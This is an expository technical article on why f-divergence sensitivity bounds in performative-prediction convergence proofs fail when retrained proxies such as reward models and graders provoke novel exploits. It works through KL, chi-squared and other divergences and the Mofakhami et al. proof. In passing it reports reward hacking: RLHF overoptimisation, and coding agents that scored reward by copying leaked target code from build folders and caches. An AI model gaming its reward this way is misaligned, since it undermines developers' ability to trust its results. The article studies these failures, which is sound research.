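# Support mismatch and novel exploits: when f-divergence sensitivity bounds fail for retrained models

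## What does a sensitivity bound promise, and what is a novel exploit?

Many AI systems rely on a proxy, a model that stands in for a judgement people cannot make every time. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers in place of human raters, an automatic grader marks reports or code, and a credit model estimates who will repay a loan. Once something of value depends on the scores, people and other models begin to optimise against them, and a high score stops being good evidence of quality, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of students' success uses the number of books in the home.

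*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that estimation error and misspecification always leave a gap between what a developer intends and what a model learns to pursue, and that strong optimisation by general-purpose AI turns this gap into loss of control. One reply is that developers can collect the gamed outputs, label them correctly and retrain the proxy. Performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are used on, has theorems that give conditions under which this retraining converges. One condition is a sensitivity bound, which requires that a small change in the proxy cause only a small change in behaviour. The theorems assume this bound and do not show whether it can hold when a retrained proxy provokes behaviour that nobody has seen before.

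Experiments with the process have had mixed results. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains against a reward model fitted to preference judgements. A much larger reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers could compare the proxy's scores with the "true" ones. The gap narrowed over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found no such levelling off when a model searched for loopholes in 72 simulated systems of rules. Each successful loophole was turned into a patch, and later strategies that violated a patch earned nothing, but the model went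 on to find subtler loopholes. The theorems do not directly cover this case, because the patches form a growing list rather than a refitted model.

### The retraining loop

Let θ stand for the parameters of the proxy, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying θ provokes some behaviour, and D(θ) denotes the probability distribution of the data that result: the answers a chatbot gives after training against reward model θ, say, together with their correct labels. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, call D the distribution map. Retraining fits the next proxy to the behaviour that the last one provoked:

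θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ).

The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly proxy θ does on data point z. Perdomo and colleagues call repeated retraining "repeated risk minimisation".

The set-up makes at least two idealising assumptions. The first is that there is enough data to find the exact minimiser in each round. The second, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in their 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, is that the map has no memory, so deploying the same θ twice yields the same distribution twice. An optimiser whose behaviour depends on earlier rounds breaks this second assumption. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, language models that restarted from a common checkpoint improved with each round, while models that continued from the previous round's version failed to recover once they had overoptimised. The continued models'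 behaviour depended on earlier proxies as well as the current one.

A proxy is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the distribution it induces, so retraining returns it unchanged. A stable proxy can still be inaccurate. Suppose a grader has access only to features that are the same in honest reports and padded ones. The best fit gives both kinds the average of their true values, writers have no reason to change their habits, and retraining produces the same grader, even though it misjudges every report. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model brings about never contradict it.

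Performative optimality is the stronger property. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower loss when each is evaluated on the distribution it induces. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that checking stability takes data from one deployment, while checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would have performed after its own deployment. A stable model can be far from optimal. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) analyses a model that predicts a single number and thereby shifts both the mean of that number (at rate μ) and its spread (at rate σ). Under squared loss, the loss at the stable point is 1 + σ²/(1 − μ)² times the lowest achievable. With μ = σ = 0.5, retraining converges to a model with twice the loss of the best one.

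### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence from three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ: for every data point, the loss curve lies above each of its tangents by at least (γ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact, so the best fit sits at the bottom of a proper bowl and not on a flat plain. The loss must be β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit of change in θ, and by at most β per unit of change in the data point. Finally, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive. For every pair of models θ and θ′,

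W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θ*, and repeated retraining reaches it from any starting point at a geometric rate:

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. With smoothness β, this shift changes the gradient of the loss by at most εβ, and with curvature γ, that change moves the next fit by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed factor.

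An example from the same paper illustrates the theorem. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1, and an outcome Y equals 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, so the term εθX is the influence of the prediction on the outcome. Under squared loss, β and γ both equal 2, so the contraction factor is ε. The paper does not write out the retraining rule, but a one-line calculation gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 (illustrative values) and start at θ = 0. The successive models are 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, and each step multiplies the distance to the stable point μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.1429 by 0.3. The performative optimum is different, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The difference in loss is small here, about 0.230 at the stable point and 0.225 at the optimum.

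Perdomo and colleagues also bound this discrepancy in general. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. A small ε therefore ensures both convergence and a stable model near the optimum.

The same kind of recursion diverges when the feedback is too strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a least-squares version in which a video platform's predicted watch time raises the actual watch time, because the platform displays the videos it rates highly. If one extra predicted minute causes 1.2 extra actual minutes, plain retraining moves 20% further from its fixed point in every round. One of Hardt's main results is that a large enough penalty on big predictions restores convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if any one of the 2020 theorem's other conditions is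 dropped. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, they construct a case in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

The bound applies to every pair of models, so it covers proxies that nobody has trained yet and the behaviour those proxies would provoke. Data from past deployments can therefore refute a proposed ε, but they cannot establish one.

### Ways to compare two distributions

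The theorem uses Wasserstein-1 distance. Other results use measures built from ratios of probabilities, and these measures depend on which outcomes were possible to begin with.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability or density. For an ordinary die, it is the numbers one to six. A distribution P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This relation can hold in only one direction. For example, a die that shows only even numbers is absolutely continuous with respect to an ordinary die, but not vice versa.

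A density ratio, the probability of an outcome under P divided by its probability under Q, requires absolute continuity. Pollsters use such ratios as weights. If pensioners make up 20% of a town but only 10% of a sample, the pollster counts each sampled pensioner twice, and 2 is the density ratio. If the sampling method can never reach a pensioner, no weight can correct the sample, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Hardt's analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the features that appear after any deployment have the same zero-probability events as a fixed reference distribution. The convergence theorem in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) measures sensitivity with chi-squared, a divergence built from density ratios that becomes infinite when probability mass moves outside the support of the distribution in the denominator.

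Two common distances avoid ratios. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. Wasserstein-1 also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. If one bus always comes at 9:00 and another always comes at 9:01, the supports of their arrival times do not overlap, so total variation takes its maximum value of 1, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is one minute. If the second bus always comes at 10:00 instead, total variation is still 1, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is sixty minutes. Using Wasserstein-1 requires first deciding how far apart two outcomes are, which is easy for arrival times but much harder for essays or programs.

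### Three kinds of report

A small example shows how these measures respond to an exploit. A grader initially sees honest reports and padded reports, each with probability 0.5. After retraining, it also sees a new kind of report with probability m, and the other two kinds each have probability (1 − m)/2. The new kind is an exploit because it scores well but is worthless.

| Kind of report | Probability before | Probability after | Density ratio, after/before |
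|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | (1 − m)/2 | 1 − m |
| Padded | 0.5 | (1 − m)/2 | 1 − m |
| Exploit | 0 | m | undefined (m/0) |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is m, and so is the Wasserstein-1 distance if every two different kinds of report are one unit apart. Both distances go to zero as the exploit becomes rare, but the exploit's density ratio is undefined no matter how small m is.

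In practice m can be large. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that agents learned to recover the target code from copies left in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run they did so in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The right value of m therefore depends on which attempts the developers collect. The exploit would appear in about one in eight training examples if a grader were refitted on all attempts, and in more than two in five if it were refitted only on rewarded ones. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files, which repaired the environment without retraining a proxy.

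### Zero probability, tiny probability and sudden jumps

A novel exploit is an output that scores well on the proxy but badly on the real goal, and that has zero or negligible probability under the reference distribution, usually the one the previous proxy induced. Zero and negligible probabilities have different mathematical consequences. A sudden jump in an exploit's frequency is a further problem, which can happen even when the exploit is not novel.

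An exploit can have a prior probability of exactly zero, as in the table above, and strategic behaviour can produce other cases. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies people who know a decision rule perfectly and change their features only when a favourable decision is worth the cost. They either move exactly to the decision boundary or stay put, which leaves an empty strip just below it. Suppose that a lender's cutoff is a credit score of 620 and that every applicant can gain up to 20 points at an acceptable cost (the 20 is an illustration, not a figure from the paper). Nobody ends up between 600 and 620. If the lender retrains and the cutoff falls to 615, applicants pile up at 615, a score that previously had probability zero. Most of them are only five points from their previous score, so the Wasserstein-1 distance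 is small, but the new distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to the old one. Real populations usually don't show such a clean gap. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which covered the whole range without a visible break at the common cutoff of 620. New York's school exams did show a break at the pass mark, until reforms in 2012 stopped teachers from nudging scores over it.

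For language models, a tiny prior probability is a more natural assumption than zero. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text a positive probability, so a strict zero arises only if the sampler cuts off unlikely words or the environment makes an action impossible. Suppose the exploit had probability one in a billion before retraining and 0.12 afterwards. The supports coincide, so absolute continuity holds and the density ratio exists, but its value at the exploit is 120 million. A theorem that requires only a shared support still applies, but a bound whose constant depends on the size of the ratio may be too loose to be useful. The developers could not have distinguished the tiny probability from zero using their records, because a log of 100,000 earlier outputs would have had only about a one in ten thousand chance of containing the exploit.

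The sudden jump concerns how an exploit's frequency depends on θ, not how probable the exploit was before. Suppose the grader in the running example gives honest and padded reports a score of 0.800 each and the exploit 0.799, and the optimiser always submits whatever scores highest, splitting ties evenly. The optimiser then never submits the exploit. If retraining raises the exploit's score to 0.801, the optimiser submits nothing else, so m goes from 0 to 1 on a change of 0.002 in a single score. If that score is the parameter, any valid ε must be at least 500, and this minimum grows without limit as the exploit's scores before and after retraining get closer to 0.800.

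Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example of this failure. A model θ between 0 and 1 predicts a number under squared loss, and the number is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 if θ is below ½. No stable model exists, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that such discontinuities are common wherever decisions depend on a cutoff. Its example is public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score below which schools step in to help. But if students' scores are spread smoothly over the range, a slight change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so D(θ) barely changes even though those students' chances jump. The danger is greatest when almost all the probability sits on one choice, which hard optimisation against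 a proxy tends to produce. Changing the distance does not help, because under any distance that distinguishes the two behaviours, the gap between them stays fixed while the change in θ shrinks to nothing.

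## What do KL, chi-squared and other f-divergences report when mass leaves the support?

In the example of the three kinds of report, the exploit's density ratio was m/0, so a measure built from density ratios needs a rule for this case. For Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-squared, the rule gives infinity whenever m is above zero, and for total variation it gives m. All three are f-divergences, and both results come from one general formula, although many papers leave out half of it.

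### The general definition

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0. When P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the divergence is

D_f(P‖Q) = the average of f(dP/dQ) over outcomes drawn from Q,

where dP/dQ is the density ratio. If P and Q are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The choice f(u) = u ln u gives KL, and f(u) = (u − 1)² gives chi-squared. Below, P is the new distribution and Q the old one unless the text reverses them.

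Because the average runs over outcomes drawn from Q, an outcome that Q never produces has no weight in it, however often P produces it. Papers handle this in different ways. *Generalization Error of f-Divergence Stabilized Algorithms via Duality* (2025) defines the divergence only for absolutely continuous P. Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, set every f-divergence to infinity when absolute continuity fails. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a definition that covers all pairs. They split P into a piece that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a singular piece, which lies entirely where Q has probability zero. The full formula is

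D_f(P‖Q) = ∫ f(dP/dQ) dQ + f∞ × (mass of the singular piece), with f∞ = the limit of f(u)/u as u → ∞.

The ratio in the integral now uses only the absolutely continuous piece. In the running example, that piece consists of the honest and padded reports, with total mass 1 − m, and the singular piece is the exploit, with mass m.

The rate f∞ follows from the ordinary formula. Suppose the exploit had a small prior probability q instead of zero. Its term in the average would be q·f(m/q), which equals m·f(u)/u with u = m/q. As q shrinks, u grows, and the term approaches m·f∞. So f(u)/u is the exploit's contribution to the divergence per unit of its mass, and f∞ is that contribution when the exploit is entirely new.

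*Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) splits the total further, into three parts. The first comes from outcomes that both distributions produce. The second is f(0) times the old probability of outcomes that have disappeared, and the third is f∞ times the new probability of outcomes that have appeared. If the two distributions share no outcomes, the first part is zero and the divergence is f(0) + f∞.

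| Divergence | f(u) | f(0) | f∞ | Value for disjoint supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, new against old | u ln u | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Chi-squared, new against old | (u − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| KL, old against new | −ln u | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√u − 1)² | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u ln(2u/(u + 1)) + ln(2/(u + 1))] | ½ ln 2 | ½ ln 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |

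The squared Hellinger distance is one minus the overlap integral ∫√(pq), where p and q are the two densities. Gerchinovitz and colleagues omit the factor ½, so their f∞ for this distance is 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences of each distribution from the average of the two. It stays finite because the average puts probability wherever either distribution does.

For KL, f(u)/u is ln u, which grows slowly but without bound as u increases. For chi-squared, it is u − 2 + 1/u, which grows about as fast as u. For total variation, it is ½(1 − 1/u) when u is above 1, which approaches ½ but never exceeds it.

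The finite entries for f(0) and f∞ are partly a convention, because adding c(u − 1) to f raises f∞ by c and lowers f(0) by c without changing any divergence between probability distributions. The shift doesn't change their sum or which of them is infinite.

The table also shows that setting every f-divergence to infinity whenever mass leaves the support is wrong. Pinto and Birmpa use this rule mainly for KL, where it agrees with the general formula. But for total variation, it would turn a difference of 0.01 into an infinite one.

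### One report in a hundred

Suppose the exploit has probability zero before retraining and m = 0.01 afterwards. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.99 for both honest and padded reports. Total variation is 0.01, with ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 from honest and padded reports together and 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 from the exploit. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − √0.99, or about 0.005. Jensen-Shannon is about 0.0035 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural), of which all but about 0.00001 comes from the exploit. For KL and chi-squared, the exploit contributes 0.01 × ∞ and the other terms are finite, so both divergences are infinite.

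Leaving out the singular piece produces a finite number that means little. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the example of P = (½, ½) and Q = (1, 0), a fair coin and one that always lands heads. The correct sum for the squared ratio is infinite because the second outcome requires division by zero, but an average over Q's outcomes alone gives ¼. In the report example, the same mistake gives a KL of −0.00995 and a chi-squared of 0.0001. The negative KL is a visible error, since no divergence can be negative. The chi-squared looks like an ordinary small change, and a program that skips outcomes with a zero denominator would return it without a warning.

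### Why the order of the arguments matters

Reversing the order swaps the roles of f(0) and f∞. The KL divergence of old against new is −ln(1 − m), which is about 0.010 for m = 0.01. It averages over old outputs, so the exploit itself adds nothing, and each old output is still possible after retraining, only slightly rarer. Even if half of all reports are exploits, this divergence is only 0.69 nats. It becomes infinite only when the old kinds of report vanish completely.

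A change in the other direction gives the opposite pattern. Suppose retraining leads everyone to stop padding, so all reports are honest. The KL divergence of new against old is then ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and chi-squared is 1. Although this is a good outcome by any ordinary standard, the KL divergence of old against new is infinite, because the probability of a padded report has fallen from 0.5 to zero.

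A sensitivity bound that holds for every pair of models must cover both orders of the divergence, since either model can come first, so it can't rely only on the order that is finite. If the bound uses KL or chi-squared, any two deployments must therefore agree on which events have probability zero. This rules out retraining that reduces an old habit's probability to zero, as well as retraining that gives positive probability to an exploit that had none.

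### Rényi divergences

Van Erven and Harremoës review a family that shows where the change from finite to infinite occurs. For distributions on finitely many outcomes, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α),

for positive α other than 1, and KL fills the gap at α = 1. With α above 1, the exponent on qᵢ is negative, so a new outcome requires division by zero and the divergence is infinite. With α between 0 and 1, both exponents are positive and a new outcome simply adds zero to the sum. The divergence is then infinite only if the two distributions have no overlap at all.

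The paper does not calculate the report example, but the formula gives (α/(1 − α)) × 0.01005 for m = 0.01 and any α below 1. This is about 0.010 at α = 0.5, 0.99 at α = 0.99 and 10 at α = 0.999. At orders just below 1, the divergence can therefore be large, though finite, even when the behaviour has changed in only one report out of a hundred.

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës also show that squared Hellinger is at most KL, which is at most ln(1 + χ²), which is at most χ². Any limit on chi-squared therefore applies to the others too, but a limit on KL does not imply any limit on chi-squared. A bound based on chi-squared needs a stronger assumption than one based on any other divergence in the table.

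### When the exploit was possible but very rare

If the exploit instead has a prior probability of 10⁻⁹, and the honest and padded reports share the rest equally, the old and new distributions have the same support and every divergence is finite. The values below compare the new distribution with the old one, again for m = 0.01.

| Exploit's prior probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
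|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0049 | 0.0035 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.151 | 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.220 | 100,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |

KL and chi-squared agree that a new exploit is infinitely far away, but they disagree by a factor of several hundred thousand about one that was merely very rare. The price f(u)/u accounts for this. At a prior of 10⁻⁹ the exploit's density ratio is ten million. The price per unit of mass is ln(10⁷) ≈ 16.1 under KL and about 10⁷ under chi-squared. Multiplied by a mass of 0.01, these prices give 0.161 and 100,000. (The familiar reports, now slightly rarer, reduce the KL total by 0.010.)

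Making the exploit a thousand times rarer adds 0.01 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.069 to KL but multiplies chi-squared by a thousand. KL grows with the logarithm of the inverse prior probability, while chi-squared grows in proportion to the inverse. Even at a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, KL would be only about 2.2 nats.

If retraining moved the proxy by one unit and the bound limited chi-squared in proportion to that move, the sensitivity constant ε would have to be at least 100,000, far too large for a condition such as εβ/γ < 1. Under KL, the minimum is 0.151. KL rises much less than chi-squared for the same shift in probability, which makes a KL bound easier to satisfy but also leaves exploits more room to grow.

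### Infinity does not rank changes

KL and chi-squared of the new distribution against the old are infinite whenever the new one puts mass outside the old support, so they can't distinguish harmless novelty from harmful novelty. Suppose one report in a hundred uses a new template that was absent from the old grader's training data but that the grader scores correctly. Refitting the grader on these reports would barely change it. Suppose instead that one report in a hundred contains forged safety data and gets full marks. Both divergences are infinite in either case, and they stay infinite whether the novel reports make up one in a million or nine in ten.

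The convergence theorem needs only a limit on how far the refitted model moves, so the harm itself does not enter it. The harmless template violates a chi-squared bound for every finite ε, yet retraining handles it easily. An infinite value therefore means that this argument for convergence is unavailable, and is no evidence that retraining will diverge.

These divergences also lose information about how far apart two distributions are when their supports don't overlap. *Spread Divergence* (Zhang, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) considers two distributions that each put all their mass on a single point of a line. The KL divergence is zero if the points coincide, and otherwise the paper treats it as undefined (the general formula makes it infinite). Moving one point closer to the other changes nothing until they meet, so an algorithm that tried to reduce the divergence by small steps would get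 no indication of which way to go.

### Bounded divergences saturate

Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are larger when a novelty is more frequent. An exploit found in one report out of a million produces a much smaller value than an exploit found in nine reports out of ten. *Limit Distribution Theory for f-divergences* (Sreekumar, Goldfeld and Kato, 2022) describes f-divergences as "highly sensitive to support mismatch" and notes that total variation cannot exceed 1. Squared Hellinger, which the paper defines without the factor ½, cannot exceed 2.

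The cap is useful when mass leaves the support, but every disjoint pair reaches it, as the two buses' arrival times did under total variation. Suppose an optimiser always submits the highest-scoring report, and its reports contain 40 invented citations each in the first round, 20 after the grader is refitted, and 10 after the next refit. A person watching would probably think the process was settling down. Between successive rounds, however, the total variation distance is 1 both times, squared Hellinger is 1, and Jensen-Shannon is 0.693 nats. The Wasserstein-1 distance, measured in citations, falls from 20 to 10.

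Saturation follows from the definition of an f-divergence, whatever the choice of f. Every f-divergence depends only on probabilities and their ratios, so relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a distance between essays or programs, but under an f-divergence a report with 20 invented citations is no closer to one with 40 than to a recipe. Because of this limitation, Pinto and Birmpa study hybrids that combine KL with the geometry of Wasserstein-1.

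### Samples from the reference cannot reveal the missing ratio

So far, all the probabilities have been known. Developers usually have only a log of past outputs, which contains almost no information about the outputs that matter most.

Suppose we estimate chi-squared from 100,000 old reports and know the exact density ratio for each one. The exploit's prior probability is 10⁻⁹ and its new probability is 0.01, so the true chi-squared is about 100,000. The reports almost certainly contain no exploit. Every ratio is then about 0.99, and the estimate is (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001, about a billion times too small. Leaving out the singular piece gives the same figure. If the reports contain one exploit, the estimate jumps to about a billion. These rare, very large estimates make the estimator correct on average.

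The log cannot distinguish a prior of 10⁻⁹ from a prior of zero, so we cannot tell from it whether the KL divergence is 0.151 nats or infinite. The bounded divergences avoid this problem because their values are practically the same for both priors.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a general limit on estimating KL from samples. Suppose an analyst knows the new distribution completely but has only N samples from the reference. No method whose high-confidence lower bound on KL is valid for all distributions can guarantee a value above ln N. The proof constructs an alternative reference that the samples cannot rule out. One such reference mixes a share 1/N of the new distribution into the old one. The density ratio of the new distribution to this mixture is at most N, so KL is at most ln N. Yet for N of at least 6, there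 is more than a one in three chance that N draws from the mixture include nothing from the added share, in which case they look exactly like draws from the old distribution.

For a log of 100,000 reports, ln N is about 11.5 nats, and no assumption-free method can certify a larger KL than that, even if the true KL is infinite. Certifying 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for an analyst who has n samples from each distribution but doesn't know either distribution.

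Comparing samples can also produce false alarms. Pinto and Birmpa point out that two finite samples generally do not have the same support, so the KL divergence between them may be infinite even if the underlying distributions overlap. For example, two batches of long essays from the same unchanged group of writers will probably have no essay in common, in which case comparing them essay by essay gives an infinite KL and a total variation of 1.

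A common way to plan for uncertainty is to prepare for every distribution within a fixed divergence of the observed data. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) describes how this method fails when the supports don't match. If the true distribution is continuous, a finite sample shares no mass with it, so the divergence between them is as large as it can be. A set wide enough to include the true distribution must then include every distribution, which makes it useless as a guide.

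Sorting the outputs into a few kinds and comparing the frequencies is a remedy only if someone has already recognised the new exploit as a separate kind. By the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues recall, transforming the data can never increase an f-divergence. The value after sorting is therefore at most the true one, and can be far below it. If the developers file the new exploit under "padded", the old frequencies are 0.5 and 0.5 and the new ones are 0.495 and 0.505. The KL divergence then falls from infinity to 0.00005 nats, and chi-squared falls from infinity to 0.0001.

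McAllester and Stratos's limit does not rule out methods that assume more about the distributions. It also does not apply if the analyst can calculate the reference probability of an output instead of counting how often it occurs. If developers can read the old language model's word-by-word probabilities, they can draw outputs from the new model and calculate the old model's probability for each. Analysts cannot calculate such probabilities for loan applicants or people who write reports for a grader, so they have to rely on an assumption for the old probability of a new trick.

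## Where does the chi-squared proof of retraining convergence assume shared support?

One of the main convergence theorems for retraining depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite when an exploit is new and almost impossible to estimate when it is very rare. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel) uses this divergence to get a guarantee for neural networks, which the 2020 theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover.

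### From parameters to predictions

The 2020 theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters θ, and such a loss has only one lowest point. A neural network's loss almost never has this shape. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the best fit occurs at several places in parameter space. Averaging two such settings usually gives a worse network.

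The loss is usually a simple function of the prediction. For example, the squared error ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y is the true value, is a parabola in ŷ whatever network produced ŷ. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. They also assume that behaviour depends only on predictions, so the distribution map becomes D(f), where f is the function that turns an input into a prediction. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions then lead to the same behaviour. This change is sensible for most proxies. Loan applicants, for example, react to their scores and not to the weights behind them.

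The paper acknowledges that behaviour often depends on decisions based on the scores, such as those a lender makes with a cutoff, and leaves that case to future work.

### Four assumptions and a rate

The base distribution is the distribution of the data before anyone deploys a model. For two proxies f and g, let ‖f − g‖² be the average squared difference between their predictions over the base distribution, and let ‖f − g‖²_h be the same average over D(h), the distribution that a proxy h induces. The theorem has four main assumptions:

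- Sensitivity: χ²(D(g), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − g‖² for every pair of proxies, with D(f) in the denominator of the density ratio.
- Bounded norm ratio: ‖f − g‖² ≤ C‖f − g‖²_h for any three proxies f, g and h, where C is at least 1.
- Strong convexity in the prediction: the loss is γ-strongly convex as before, but as a function of the prediction instead of the parameters.
- Bounded gradient: the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction never exceeds M in size.

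The conditions on the loss are mild. Squared error has γ = 1, and if predictions and true values both lie between 0 and 1, then M = 1. The theorem also needs a convex class of prediction functions, meaning that the weighted average of any two available functions is available too. Under these conditions, a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two proxies by at most

√(Cε) M/γ.

If this factor is below 1, retraining converges geometrically to a unique stable proxy. The sensitivity constant appears under a square root because the assumption bounds the chi-squared divergence by a squared distance.

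The chi-squared proof drops Perdomo and colleagues' requirement that the gradient change smoothly with the data, but it assumes a stronger form of sensitivity. If no two outcomes are more than d apart, the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most (d/2)√χ². A chi-squared bound therefore implies a Wasserstein-1 bound with constant (d/2)√ε, but the converse is false.

### The proof, step by step

Suppose f and g are two deployed proxies, and retraining replaces them with f⁺ and g⁺. The proof has to show that f⁺ and g⁺ are closer together than f and g. Let p_f and p_g be the densities of D(f) and D(g), and let ℓ′(g⁺) be the slope of the loss at the prediction of g⁺.

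On D(f), the best fit is f⁺. Shifting the predictions from g⁺ towards f⁺ must therefore reduce the average loss there, and strong convexity sets a minimum rate for the reduction:

∫ (f⁺ − g⁺) ℓ′(g⁺) p_f dz ≤ −γ‖f⁺ − g⁺‖²_f.

On D(g), the best fit is g⁺, so the beginning of the same shift cannot reduce the average loss:

∫ (f⁺ − g⁺) ℓ′(g⁺) p_g dz ≥ 0.

Both inequalities rely on the convexity of the class, since a small step from one refitted proxy towards the other might otherwise lead to a function that isn't available. Subtracting one from the other and replacing the slope with its maximum M gives

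γ‖f⁺ − g⁺‖²_f ≤ M ∫ |f⁺ − g⁺| · |p_g − p_f| dz.

No density ratio has appeared so far, and the inequality holds even if D(f) and D(g) have no outcome in common. The left side contains the square of ‖f⁺ − g⁺‖_f, the typical disagreement between the refitted proxies on data from D(f). To cancel one factor of it, the proof needs the same quantity on the right. Mofakhami and colleagues obtain it by multiplying and dividing by p_f, which turns the integral into

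∫ |f⁺ − g⁺| · |p_g/p_f − 1| · p_f dz.

This is an average over D(f) of a product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other. The root-mean-square of f⁺ − g⁺ is ‖f⁺ − g⁺‖_f, as required. The root-mean-square of p_g/p_f − 1 is the square root of χ²(D(g), D(f)), by the definition of chi-squared. After cancellation,

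‖f⁺ − g⁺‖_f ≤ (M/γ) √χ²(D(g), D(f)) ≤ (M√ε/γ) ‖f − g‖.

The left side still averages over D(f), while the right side averages over the base distribution. Using the bounded norm ratio to convert the left side to the base distribution introduces a factor of √C and gives the rate stated above.

The proof assumes shared support when it divides by p_f. Suppose D(f) consists of honest and padded reports, with probability 0.5 each, while D(g) contains these with probability 0.495 each and an exploit with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the refitted graders differ by 0.1 on each familiar kind of report and by 1 on the exploit. Such a large difference is plausible because f⁺ is fitted to data with no exploits, so the data don't determine how it scores one. The integral before the division is 0.011, of which 0.01 comes from the exploit. An average over D(f) gives the exploit no weight, so the Cauchy–Schwarz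 product would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is eleven times too small to be an upper bound. Defining chi-squared as infinite here makes the inequality true again, but the inequality then doesn't limit how far apart the refitted graders are.

Perdomo and colleagues avoid this division because they measure the distance between the models' parameters. That distance is a single number, so the proof does not have to average it over the data. A difference in predictions varies from one input to the next, and averaging it over D(f) leaves out the outputs that D(f) never produces.

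### New behaviour violates the sensitivity assumption

The sensitivity assumption covers every pair of proxies in both orders. Like any such chi-squared bound, it therefore requires all the distributions that the proxies can induce to have the same support. If an exploit appears once in a million reports under one grader and never under another, no finite ε satisfies the assumption, even if the graders' scores differ by only a thousandth. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and call the stronger assumption "a price we have to pay" for covering neural networks.

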